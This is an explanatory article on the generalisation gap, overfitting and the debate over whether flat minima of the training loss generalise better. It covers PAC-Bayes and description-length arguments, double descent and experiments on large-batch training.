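# Sharp and flat minima, the generalisation gap, and how data preparation affects overfitting in neural networks

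## What do "generalisation gap", "overfitting" and "sharp minimum" mean?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples that come with correct answers. A trained network usually does better on those examples than on new ones from the same source, and the difference is the generalisation gap. According to one well-known account, the gap is large when training ends at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights makes the fit much worse, and small when it ends at a flat one, where the same change barely affects the fit. Preparing the data before training (rescaling it, adding altered copies, removing bad examples) also changes the gap, and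 flatness may or may not be the reason.

### Loss, test sets and the gap

A loss function scores a single prediction, and lower is better. For classification, the usual choice in training is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A network that gives equal probability to each of ten classes has a cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.3, on every example. The cruder 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

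Write w for the weights, f(x; w) for the network's output on input x, y for the correct answer and ℓ for the loss. The definitions below follow Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*. The training loss is the average over the N examples of the training set:

L̂(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w))

The expected loss is the average over everything the source of the data could produce, each case weighted by its probability:

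L(w) = E[ℓ(y, f(x; w))]

The generalisation gap is L(w) − L̂(w). Jakubovitz and colleagues take the absolute value and call it the "generalization error", a name that others use for L(w). When measured with accuracy instead of loss, the gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data.

Nobody has all the data needed to compute L(w), so practitioners estimate it by the average loss on a test set of held-back examples. The estimate is fair if the test examples come independently from the same source as the training examples and played no part in building the model. Practitioners therefore use a third set, the validation set, to compare candidates when deciding how large the network should be and when to stop training. If they compare candidates on the test set instead, the test loss of the chosen network will tend to be lower than its true loss. In *Understanding deep learning requires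 rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) acknowledge this problem in their own results. They report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, and add in a footnote that a rigorous claim of improvement would need another, untouched test set.

Accuracy measured on a finite test set also has sampling error. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has n examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% on 10,000 examples that is 0.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.6 points to either side. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report an accuracy of 88.5% for one network on these images, with an interval from 87.9 to 89.2. Another network's accuracy of 89.7%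 on a test set of only 2,000 images has an interval about twice as wide. Two models half a point apart on 10,000 images may well be equally good, though comparing them on the same images is usually somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

A model with a smaller generalisation gap is not necessarily better. Suppose (the figures are invented) that model A has 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on the test set, while model B has 70% and 65%. A is the better model, although its gap is 20 points and B's is only 5. A program that guesses at random among ten classes has no gap, on average. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) notes that the gap leaves open how good the two errors are in absolute terms. The gap does rank models when all of them fit the training data perfectly, because the gap in error rate is then equal to the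 test error. Much research on neural networks studies such models, which is probably why authors so readily treat the gap and the test error as interchangeable. In other cases, a method can narrow the gap just by fitting the training data worse.

### Other things called a gap

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) use "generalization gap" for the test accuracy a network loses when each weight update uses a large batch of examples instead of a small one. They state that they are not studying the difference between training and test accuracy. "Large-batch gap" is a clearer name for their quantity. One of their networks reached 99.1% training accuracy and 63.1% test accuracy with small batches, and 99.6% and 57.8% with large batches. The generalisation gaps (training minus test accuracy) are 36 and 42 points, while the large-batch gap is 5. When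 two runs fit the training data equally well, the large-batch gap equals the difference between their generalisation gaps, so evidence about one is relevant to the other.

People also use "gap" for the difference in accuracy between an old test set and a newly collected one, which does not involve training accuracy. Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure for CIFAR-10 and found accuracies 3 to 15 points lower on the new images. They use "generalization gap" for only one part of this drop, the chance error in the new sample, and attribute most of the drop to a difference between the two sources of images.

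### Overfitting

Overfitting means fitting features of the training sample that do not hold in new data, which makes performance on new data worse. For example, if ten noisy measurements scatter around a straight line, the line misses most of them slightly. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten, but it may swing wildly between them and so predict new points badly. Underfitting is the opposite failure, as when a straight line is fitted to points that follow a curve and does badly on old and new points alike.

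The classic symptom of overfitting during training is test accuracy that peaks and then declines while training accuracy keeps rising. Early stopping remedies this by halting training near the peak. A generalisation gap alone is weaker evidence of overfitting. Model A above has a gap of 20 points, but perhaps no smaller network or shorter training run would get more than 80% of new cases right. In that case, the perfect fit has done no visible harm. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this "benign interpolation" because the more common term, "benign overfitting", sounds like a contradiction.

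### Where training stops: sharp and flat minima

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. At each step SGD picks B training examples at random, averages their gradients and moves the weights a little the other way:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(wₖ)

Here α is the step size and B is the batch size, typically 32 to 512 according to Keskar and colleagues. The average gradient over a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. The noise shrinks roughly with the square root of B, so raising B from 32 to 512 cuts it by a factor of about four.

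A minimum is a setting of the weights at which the training loss is lower than at all nearby settings. Large networks have many minima, and training rarely reaches one exactly, so in practice the word means the point where training stops.

Imagine a network with a single weight, and plot its training loss against that weight. Near a minimum w₀ the curve is close to a parabola:

L̂(w) ≈ L̂(w₀) + ½h(w − w₀)²

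The number h is the second derivative, or curvature. If h is 100, moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, and the minimum is sharp. If h is 1, the same move raises the loss by only 0.005, and the minimum is flat. Both minima can have the same training loss, so we can't always tell from the training loss which kind the network has reached.

With many weights, h is replaced by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. A small move δ away from the minimum raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. Along an eigenvector of H, this reduces to the one-weight case, and a step of length ε raises the loss by about ½λε², where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Because the eigenvalues can differ, the same minimum can be sharp in some directions and flat in others.

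Researchers summarise the eigenvalues as a single number in more than one way. The largest eigenvalue gives the rise in loss in the worst direction. The trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, gives the average rise under random nudges. If every weight receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected rise is ½σ² times the trace. The two measures can rank minima differently. For example, a minimum with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of zero is a hundred times sharper than a minimum with a thousand eigenvalues of 1 when measured by the largest eigenvalue, but ten times flatter when measured by the trace. Even a network with 1.65 million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 2.7 trillion entries. Researchers therefore estimate a few eigenvalues without writing the matrix out, or use a measure that is easier to compute, such as the highest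 loss they can find in a small box around the weights.

### Preparing the data

Preprocessing applies a fixed transformation to the inputs before training, such as dividing every pixel value by 255. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as shifted or mirrored photographs, with their original labels. Data selection decides which examples go into the training set, for instance by leaving out duplicates.

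The term "whitening" is also used loosely. Zhang and colleagues standardised each CIFAR-10 image by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its (adjusted) standard deviation, using a software function with "whitening" in its name. Strictly, whitening is a linear transformation that also removes the correlations between input features.

### Why capacity does not explain the gap

The traditional explanation for a small generalisation gap is that the model's capacity, the range of functions it can fit, is limited. If a model cannot memorise its training data but fits them anyway, it must have found a pattern that holds more widely. Networks with more weights than training examples seem to lack this limit, and ten years ago Zhang and colleagues showed that they do lack it. They trained a small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with 1,649,402 weights, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10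 training images, with augmentation and the other usual methods of preventing overfitting switched off. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings.

| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 |

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so test accuracy is at chance. The network still fitted them perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. It also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.2% of random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the network still fitted them all, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Architecture, size and optimiser were the same in both rows of the table,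 so none of these can explain the gap without reference to the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment rules out the reply that the network's effective capacity is low because SGD reaches only a small part of what the network could express. If SGD could reach so few functions, training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not. The measures against overfitting were not essential to generalisation either. With random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the same network reached 89.05% test accuracy on true labels, about three points more than without them. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) conclude in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

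Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the fuss overdone. Gaussian processes, a much older kind of model, also fit noisy labels and still generalise reasonably, and he argues that decades-old theory covers both cases. His simplest example is a bound that ignores how many functions a model could fit. Before seeing any data, assign every function a prior probability P. Then, for the error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ being any small number one chooses),

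L ≤ L̂ + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

where P now belongs to the function that training found. Some arithmetic shows how this separates the two rows of the table. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, so a function that reproduces a random labelling will almost always have a P of around 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ or less. The square root then comes to about 1.07, and since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing. A function that fits the true labels can have a far larger P, if it is simple by the standard that the prior encodes.

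That seems right, but it leaves open why SGD should find functions that a sensible prior favours. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that "simple" has no fixed meaning for a single function, because a function with a short description in one encoding may have a long one in another. Some property of the solution, beyond the size of the network, must explain why it generalises, and flatness is one candidate.

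### Double descent

The classical picture of overfitting is a U-shaped curve. As a model grows, its test error first falls, because it can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises as it begins to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that the error can fall again if the model keeps growing. They fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values, and varied the number of features in that layer. Test error traced the U and peaked at 10,000 features, where the network was useless as a classifier. This is the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model is only just large enough to fit every example. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U, so stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have produced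 a worse model.

Their explanation is that a model at the threshold can fit the data in essentially only one way, and that fit is contorted. Larger models can fit the data perfectly in many ways, some of them smoother and with smaller weights, and training tends to pick those. Training error stays at zero beyond the threshold, so as models grow and test error falls, the generalisation gap shrinks too.

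How much double descent matters in practice is open to dispute. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recounts that it can also appear as the training set grows or as training goes on, and that wrong labels make the peak much higher. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that suitable regularisation, meaning any method that discourages complicated fits, should remove the peak, and that studies that scale up language models generally do not show one. The second descent also does not mean that larger models always generalise better, a reading that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explicitly rejects.

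The cause of the peak in deep networks is not fully understood. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image networks on entirely random labels and measured a test cross-entropy of 8.7 near the threshold, far worse than the 2.3 from assigning every class equal probability. Averaging the predictions of many weight settings, sampled with added noise, reduced the cross-entropy to 2.3. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on a single, overconfident setting of the weights.

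In such large models, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and some generalise much better than others. Zhang and colleagues considered using curvature to identify the better ones and found a case where this fails. In a linear model with more weights than examples, every perfect fit has the same Hessian, so all the minima are equally sharp, including those that generalise badly. In deep networks, which are not linear in their weights, curvature does differ between minima.

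## Why might a flat minimum generalise better?

Curvature is a property of the training loss, so its relevance to unseen data is not obvious. Researchers have given four main arguments that it does matter. Three concern the size of the generalisation gap at a flat minimum, and the fourth concerns why training would end at one.

### The shifted landscape

The training loss and the test loss average over different examples from the same source, so as functions of the weights they should have similar shapes without coinciding. Suppose that the network has one weight, and that the test loss is simply the training loss moved sideways by a distance d. At the training minimum, the test loss then exceeds the training loss by the cost of moving the weight by d, which is about

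½hd²

As in the previous section, a shift of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 at curvature 1 and by 0.5 at curvature 100. *ZENITH* (2026), which introduces a training method, extends this to many weights by showing that the loss rises by at most half the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian times the squared length of the shift. This is an upper limit because the shift may not point in the sharpest direction.

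Something like this shift occurs in real networks. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) trained a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They took three weight settings from the path of SGD and plotted training loss and test error over the plane through them. The two surfaces had similar shapes but were shifted relative to each other. SGD had stayed near the edge of a wide low region. Averaging several settings from its path gave a more central point with slightly higher training loss and clearly lower test error. A plane covers only two of a very large number of directions, so the plots can't show how large the shift is overall.

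This argument assumes that d is the same at sharp and flat minima, which there is good reason to doubt. The training loss usually has a small slope g at the lowest point of the expected loss, because the training examples are a finite sample. Training removes this slope by moving the weight a distance of about g/h, where h is the curvature. Substituting d = g/h into the formula gives an extra loss of g²/(2h), which for a given g is smaller at a sharper minimum. If g is 0.1, the extra loss is 0.005 at curvature 1 but only 0.00005 at curvature 100. Sharp minima do worse only if g grows faster than the square root of the curvature.

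Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, make this objection in general form. They use an estimate of the gap that Takeuchi published in 1976:

gap ≈ (1/N) Tr(H⁻¹C)

Here C measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next, Tr is the trace, and curvature enters through the inverse of H. When the model's probabilities are exactly right, C equals H, and the gap is the number of weights divided by N whatever the curvature. Thomas and colleagues computed the estimate for five small architectures on three image collections, shrinking the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute the matrices exactly. The estimate matched the measured gap closely, while the trace of the Hessian tracked the gap much less well. They computed H and C on test data and discarded the smallest eigenvalues, which would otherwise dominate the inverse,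 so the formula is more useful for diagnosing a gap than for predicting one. The formula still undermines the simple picture, because curvature alone does not determine how far the landscape shifts.

### Fewer bits to describe

The second argument is older and does not involve test data. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) observes that a sharp minimum requires precise weights, while at a flat one many weights can be rough. We can communicate a weight between −1 and 1 by halving the interval, writing one binary digit for the half that contains the weight, and repeating until the remaining interval is within the tolerance. An error Δ in the weight raises the loss by ½hΔ², where h is the curvature, so going from curvature 1 to curvature 100 makes the tolerance ten times tighter for the same rise in loss. The sharper minimum therefore takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more bits for every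 weight with that curvature.

The minimum description length principle links flatness to generalisation. It holds that the best model of some data minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe its errors. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) states that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs. This condition is hard to meet. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits, and the small Inception network that memorised random labels has 1.65 million weights, so each weight would have to contain less than 0.1 bits on average. The network would have to work with nearly all of its weights set to almost any plausible value.

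Hinton and van Camp found a scheme that can describe a weight in a tenth of a bit, which repeated halving cannot do. A sender and a receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution P for the weights. Training produces a second distribution Q, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The sender uses random bits to draw one setting of the weights from Q, and sends it in a code based on P together with the network's remaining errors. The receiver can then reconstruct all the training data, rerun the training to recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver recovers these bits too, their number is subtracted from the length of the code for the weights. The net length is the average of ln(Q/P) over Q, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q. A weight adds nothing to this length if its distribution has the same centre and width under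 Q as under P.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested a training method based on their version of the argument on 200 noisy points in two classes, where no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that floor, while ten trained to find flat minima ended at most 0.25 points above it. Only one of the 20 hidden units remained active in the flat networks. Low curvature alone was not quite enough, so their method also favours equal flatness in all directions. For a given total volume of tolerated weights, the description is shortest when shifting any weight by its tolerance changes the output by the same amount.

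*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks can compress their training data even when the compressed size includes the weights. This answers the objection that a network with so many weights cannot be a short description of anything, but it does not show that flatness is responsible.

The weakness of this argument is that the number of bits depends on the prior P used in the code, and no P is right for every problem. Hinton and van Camp let the data determine the mean and width of theirs, which they called "a funny kind of prior". The tolerances also depend on how the network is parameterised. Rescaling its layers can change them without changing any predictions, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) traces the problem with flatness back to these KL arguments.

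### The PAC-Bayes bound

The same KL divergence appears in a theorem about the gap. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the "Bayes" refers to the two distributions P and Q. Choose P before seeing the data. Then, for a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every distribution Q satisfies

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

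where E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q. The bound has nearly the same form as Wilson's in the previous section, with KL in place of ln(1/P). It holds for all Q at once, so Q may depend on the training data.

Let P be Gaussian noise of width s around zero, and let Q be the same noise around the trained weights w. The KL divergence is then ‖w‖²/(2s²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With 50,000 examples and ‖w‖² = 100, the logarithm in the bound is negligible.

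| Noise width s | KL | KL in bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 7,200 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 721,000 | 2.2 |

A penalty of 0.22 is informative, but a penalty of 2.2 is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. The description-length argument leads to the same conclusion, because 7,200 bits is far below the 166,000 bits in the CIFAR-10 labels, while 721,000 bits is far above.

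Flatness matters because the first term on the right is the training loss of the noisy network. Noise of width s raises that loss by about ½s² times the trace of the Hessian. Wide noise makes the penalty small, but it keeps the training loss low only if the minimum is flat. With the figures above, if the loss at the minimum is zero and the trace is 1, the best s is about 0.28 and the total is about 0.12. If the trace is 100, the best s is about 0.06 and the total is about 0.55. Trying several widths adds very little to the bound, and the calculation assumes the loss is exactly quadratic near the minimum. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) proves a related bound for models that join a neural network to a scientific equation. That bound uses the highest training loss within a small radius of the weights instead of the average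 under noise, and its penalty also grows with the squared norm and shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

This is the most rigorous of the four arguments, but its guarantee covers the noisy network, not the one people actually use, which is in the middle of the cloud. The guarantee is also only an upper limit, so a sharp minimum with a useless bound may still generalise well. The bound depends on the norm as well as on flatness. If the squared norm were 10,000 instead of 100, the penalty at s = 0.1 would be 2.2 however flat the minimum was. In practice, the bounds are often looser than ones that just count the weights. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, but add that Dziugaite and Roy obtained meaningful values for flat minima in 2017.

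A bound based on the weights' distance from zero is needlessly loose, because the weights may move far during training for reasons unrelated to the particular sample. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) instead starts from how far the trained weights scatter around their average over possible training sets, and includes a separate term for flatness. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), networks that start from the same weights but train on different samples end in the same basin of the test loss, and the region they cover widens as the samples get larger. The flatness account predicts a wide basin. But a bound that must hold for every set of weights in the region at once loosens as the region widens, even though more data should narrow the generalisation gap.

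### Volume

A separate question is why training should end in a flat minimum. One answer is that flat minima take up more volume. If one basin is twice as wide as another in each of M directions, it has 2ᴹ times the volume, so a random search would be far more likely to land in it. In high dimensions, even a slight difference in width is enough. In a small network with 270,000 weights, a basin 10% wider in every direction has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

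Ordinary training does not find minima that generalise badly, so Huang and colleagues created some to test whether they are narrow. They added a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a second set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training and this "poisoned" training both reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% with ordinary training and 28.2% with poisoned training. The poisoned minimum was much sharper, and by their estimate the basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. They also trained one network with 13 different methods, two of which use no gradients. All 13 solutions generalised far better than a linear model that fitted the training data perfectly but had only 49% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the shape of the loss matters more for generalisation than any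 peculiarity of SGD.

Huang and colleagues connect flatness to generalisation through the distance between the class boundary and the training points. Small changes to the weights shift the boundary. If it runs close to the training points, some of them end up on the wrong side and the loss jumps. A flat minimum therefore keeps its boundary away from the data, so new points near the old ones get the same label. To test this explanation, they arranged two classes in rings with so little space between them that the simple circular boundary would be a sharp minimum. The networks missed the circle and fitted a more contorted boundary that stayed away from most of the points.

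A weakness of the volume argument is that the number of minima matters as well as their size. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that training could miss flat minima if less flat ones are numerous enough. In some simplified networks that physicists can analyse exactly, narrow minima greatly outnumber the wide ones that generalise well, as Baldassi and Lauditi (2021) describe in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*. Simple algorithms can still reach the wide minima, so something about how the algorithms move must favour them. SGD, for its part, does not search at random, since it starts at a particular point and moves downhill. Huang and colleagues leave open how to define volume so that rescaling the weights does not change it. They also created their bad minima deliberately, using wrong labels, so their comparison does not reflect the choice that training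 faces in practice.

### Theorems for small networks

Recent proofs have made parts of these arguments exact, mostly for networks with two layers of weights. They often start by showing that a flat minimum gives a smooth function, one whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a small change to a first-layer weight affects later layers in much the same way as a small change to the input. For a network that fits its data perfectly under squared loss, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to the average squared sensitivity of the output to the weights. A small trace therefore also limits the sensitivity to the inputs.

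Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves this for a version of the trace that leaves out rescalings, and also proves that SGD can be stable at a minimum only if this trace is at most 2B/α, where B is the batch size and α the step size. The result limits the sensitivity only at the training inputs. To show that the generalisation gap is small, Miyagawa has to assume that the training inputs cover the space well enough for new inputs to fall close to them. This assumption becomes much harder to satisfy as the number of input dimensions grows.

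How much harder? Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, work out rates for two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their flat minima are those where full-batch gradient descent with step size α can settle, which requires the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian to be at most 2/α. (Above that, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.) The network need not fit the data perfectly. If the labels and outputs are bounded and the inputs are spread evenly over a ball in k dimensions, the generalisation gap of every such minimum is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

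N^(−1/(2k+2))

So flatness implies generalisation here, in the sense that the gap goes to zero as the data grow, but the bound shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as much data when k is 1 and about four million times as much when k is 10. The proof technique explains only part of this, since Liang and colleagues also show that the worst-case gap cannot shrink faster than N^(−2/(k+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and more than 10¹⁵ times as much in 100. For networks with small weights, the corresponding bound shrinks as N^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions.

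A network can fit noise and still count as flat because the Hessian averages over the training examples. A hidden unit that is active on only a few of them adds little curvature, even if its weights are huge. In a high-dimensional ball, there are a great many directions in which a unit can cut off a thin cap near the surface containing only a few points. The network can then fit the noise in those points one cap at a time.

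Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering" and observed it in their experiments. They fitted 512 noisy samples of a linear function in 10 dimensions. With large steps and no weight decay, each hidden unit ended up active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, roughly the size of the noise. With small steps and weight decay, the error was 0.055. In a second experiment they varied the dimension from 1 to 5. At five dimensions, 16 times as much data reduced the error of the flat solutions by only about a quarter, but reduced the error with weight decay by more than three quarters. These results show that a low largest eigenvalue is a weak guarantee of good generalisation by itself, but the figures do not carry over to image recognition, because the rates depend on the shape of the data and real photographs do not fill a ball evenly.

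In other settings, flatness gives no guarantee of good generalisation. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs an artificial loss that is smooth and convex, so it has no separate valleys. With probability at least one half, the training loss has both a flat minimum that generalises poorly and a sharp one that generalises as well as possible.

In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) get a positive result by considering only the flattest solutions. They study two-layer networks with homogeneous hidden units, such as ReLUs, for which multiplying a unit's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. Rescaling can make a bad solution in such a network flatter, and they ask how much flatter. They assume Gaussian inputs, as many examples as input dimensions, at least as many hidden units as examples, and labels that depend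 on only a few directions in the input. They call a perfect fit bad if its first-layer weights are nearly perpendicular to those directions. For ReLU units, even after the most favourable rescaling, the trace at a bad solution is about √N times the lowest possible value for any perfect fit, where N is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

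Other kinds of bad solution might still be among the flattest. To exclude them, Vardhan and colleagues also assume that each label is a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction in the input, that a small network of the same type can reproduce the labels almost exactly, and that the labels contain very little noise. Then every perfect fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises, and its excess loss on new data falls as a power of N. No hidden unit in these solutions has a large output weight, which is nearly the opposite of shattering. The noise condition is severe, since with 1,000 examples and 2,000 hidden units the noise must be below roughly a thousandth of the signal. Vardhan and colleagues expect a finer analysis to allow more noise. When the noise is large, however, every perfect fit is about as sharp as a bad one, so flatness no longer distinguishes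 good fits from bad ones.

Vardhan and colleagues tested the theory with 500 examples in 100 dimensions. The flattest solution generalised in most of the cases that the theorem covers. It did not generalise for ReLU units with a single relevant direction, where one of the technical assumptions does not hold, or when the labels depended on 50 directions in a way that two layers cannot represent well. No known training method provably reaches the flattest solutions outside a few special models, so the theorem may describe networks that ordinary training never reaches.

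## Do large batches generalise worse because they end in sharp minima?

A large batch lets many processors share the work of each weight update, so training can finish sooner. But large batches often gave lower test accuracy, which Keskar and colleagues attributed to sharp minima. Their 2016 experiments are still the usual evidence for the view that flat minima generalise better. The measurements have held up, but later work has shown that large batches need not generalise worse, and that the step size also strongly affects how sharp the final minimum is.

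### The 2016 experiments

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, a relative of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. F1 and F2 are fully connected networks for handwritten digits and recorded speech. C1 to C4 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, and C2 and C4 are deeper than C1 and C3. The small batches had 256 examples, and the large ones had 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR images were not preprocessed. They trained each network five times from different random starting points, continuing each run until the loss stopped improving.

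They measured sharpness by the highest training loss they could find in a small box around the trained weights w:

sharpness = 100 × [max L̂(w + δ) − L̂(w)] / [1 + L̂(w)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε(|wᵢ| + 1)

With ε set to 0.001, each weight can move by up to 0.001 plus a thousandth of its size. The search stopped after ten iterations, so it may not have found the highest point in the box.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
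|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| F2 | Speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

On all six networks, large batches gave lower test accuracy and sharper minima. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the lower test accuracy was not due to a failure to fit the training data.

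If the training loss of C2 was close to zero, the large-batch solution's sharpness of 925 means that the loss rose by about 9 somewhere in the box. The search around the small-batch solution raised the loss by less than 0.1. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces a loss of only 2.3, so a tiny change to the large-batch weights made a nearly perfect fit far worse than guessing. However, the loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in a subspace with perhaps 5% of the dimensions and was fairly flat in most others.

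Keskar and colleagues attributed all this to the noise in small-batch gradients. The noise can knock the weights out of a narrow basin but not out of a wide one, so the weights keep moving until they reach a wide basin. Large-batch gradients have too little noise for this, so the weights settle in a basin near their starting point. The small-batch solutions did end 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as the large-batch ones.

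A warm-start experiment gave similar evidence. They trained a network for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with batches of 256 and saved the weights after each epoch. They then trained from each of the 100 sets of saved weights for another 100 epochs with large batches. The runs that started from early weights ended in sharp minima with poor test accuracy. Those that started from later weights ended in flatter minima and had better test accuracy, as one would expect if small-batch training had already found a wide basin. But these runs had also had more small-batch training, which could have improved them for some other reason.

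Keskar and colleagues were emphatic that "over-fitting" did not cause the large-batch deficit. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline, as it does in classic overfitting, so early stopping would not have helped. But the networks could still have overfitted in a broader sense, and the sharp-minimum account more or less implies that they did.

Keskar and colleagues' own results also give some reason to doubt the account. Large batches raised sharpness by a factor of 167 on F1 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On C3, they raised sharpness by only a factor of 9 but lowered accuracy by 3 points. Comparisons across different data sets are rough, but an appendix has a better one. It reports an attempt to improve large-batch training with "conservative training", which takes several small steps on each batch and penalises moving far from the current weights. On F2, this raised test accuracy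 from 59.5% to 61.9% while sharpness tripled, from 311 to 928. On C4, it brought accuracy to 62.5%, close to the small-batch result, with a sharpness of 355 compared with 13 for small batches. Data augmentation also recovered much of the lost accuracy while leaving the minima fairly sharp. Keskar and colleagues concluded that these remedies were incomplete, but the results show that a network can recover most of the lost accuracy without reaching a minimum as flat as the small-batch one.

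### Equalising the number of updates

One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 391 updates with batches of 128 but about 12 with batches of 4,096, so a large-batch network trained for the same number of epochs gets about 1/32 as many updates. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) asked whether having fewer updates explained the large-batch gap. They trained several networks using SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. On CIFAR-10, the 44-layer ResNet-44 reached 92.8% accuracy on held-out images with batches of 128, and 86.1% with batches of 4,096 and all other settings unchanged.

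They then made three changes. First, they multiplied the step size α by √32, or about 5.7. The random part of each SGD step has a variance proportional to α²/B, where B is the batch size, so this kept the variance constant when B grew by a factor of 32. Accuracy rose to 89.3%. Second, they changed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and standard deviation over the current batch. These statistics are less noisy in a larger batch, so the network behaves differently in training. They computed the statistics over slices of 128 examples, as if the large batch were many small ones, and accuracy rose to 90.5%. Third, they trained for 32 times as many epochs, so that the number of updates matched the small-batch run. Accuracy rose to 93.1%, slightly above the small-batch result.

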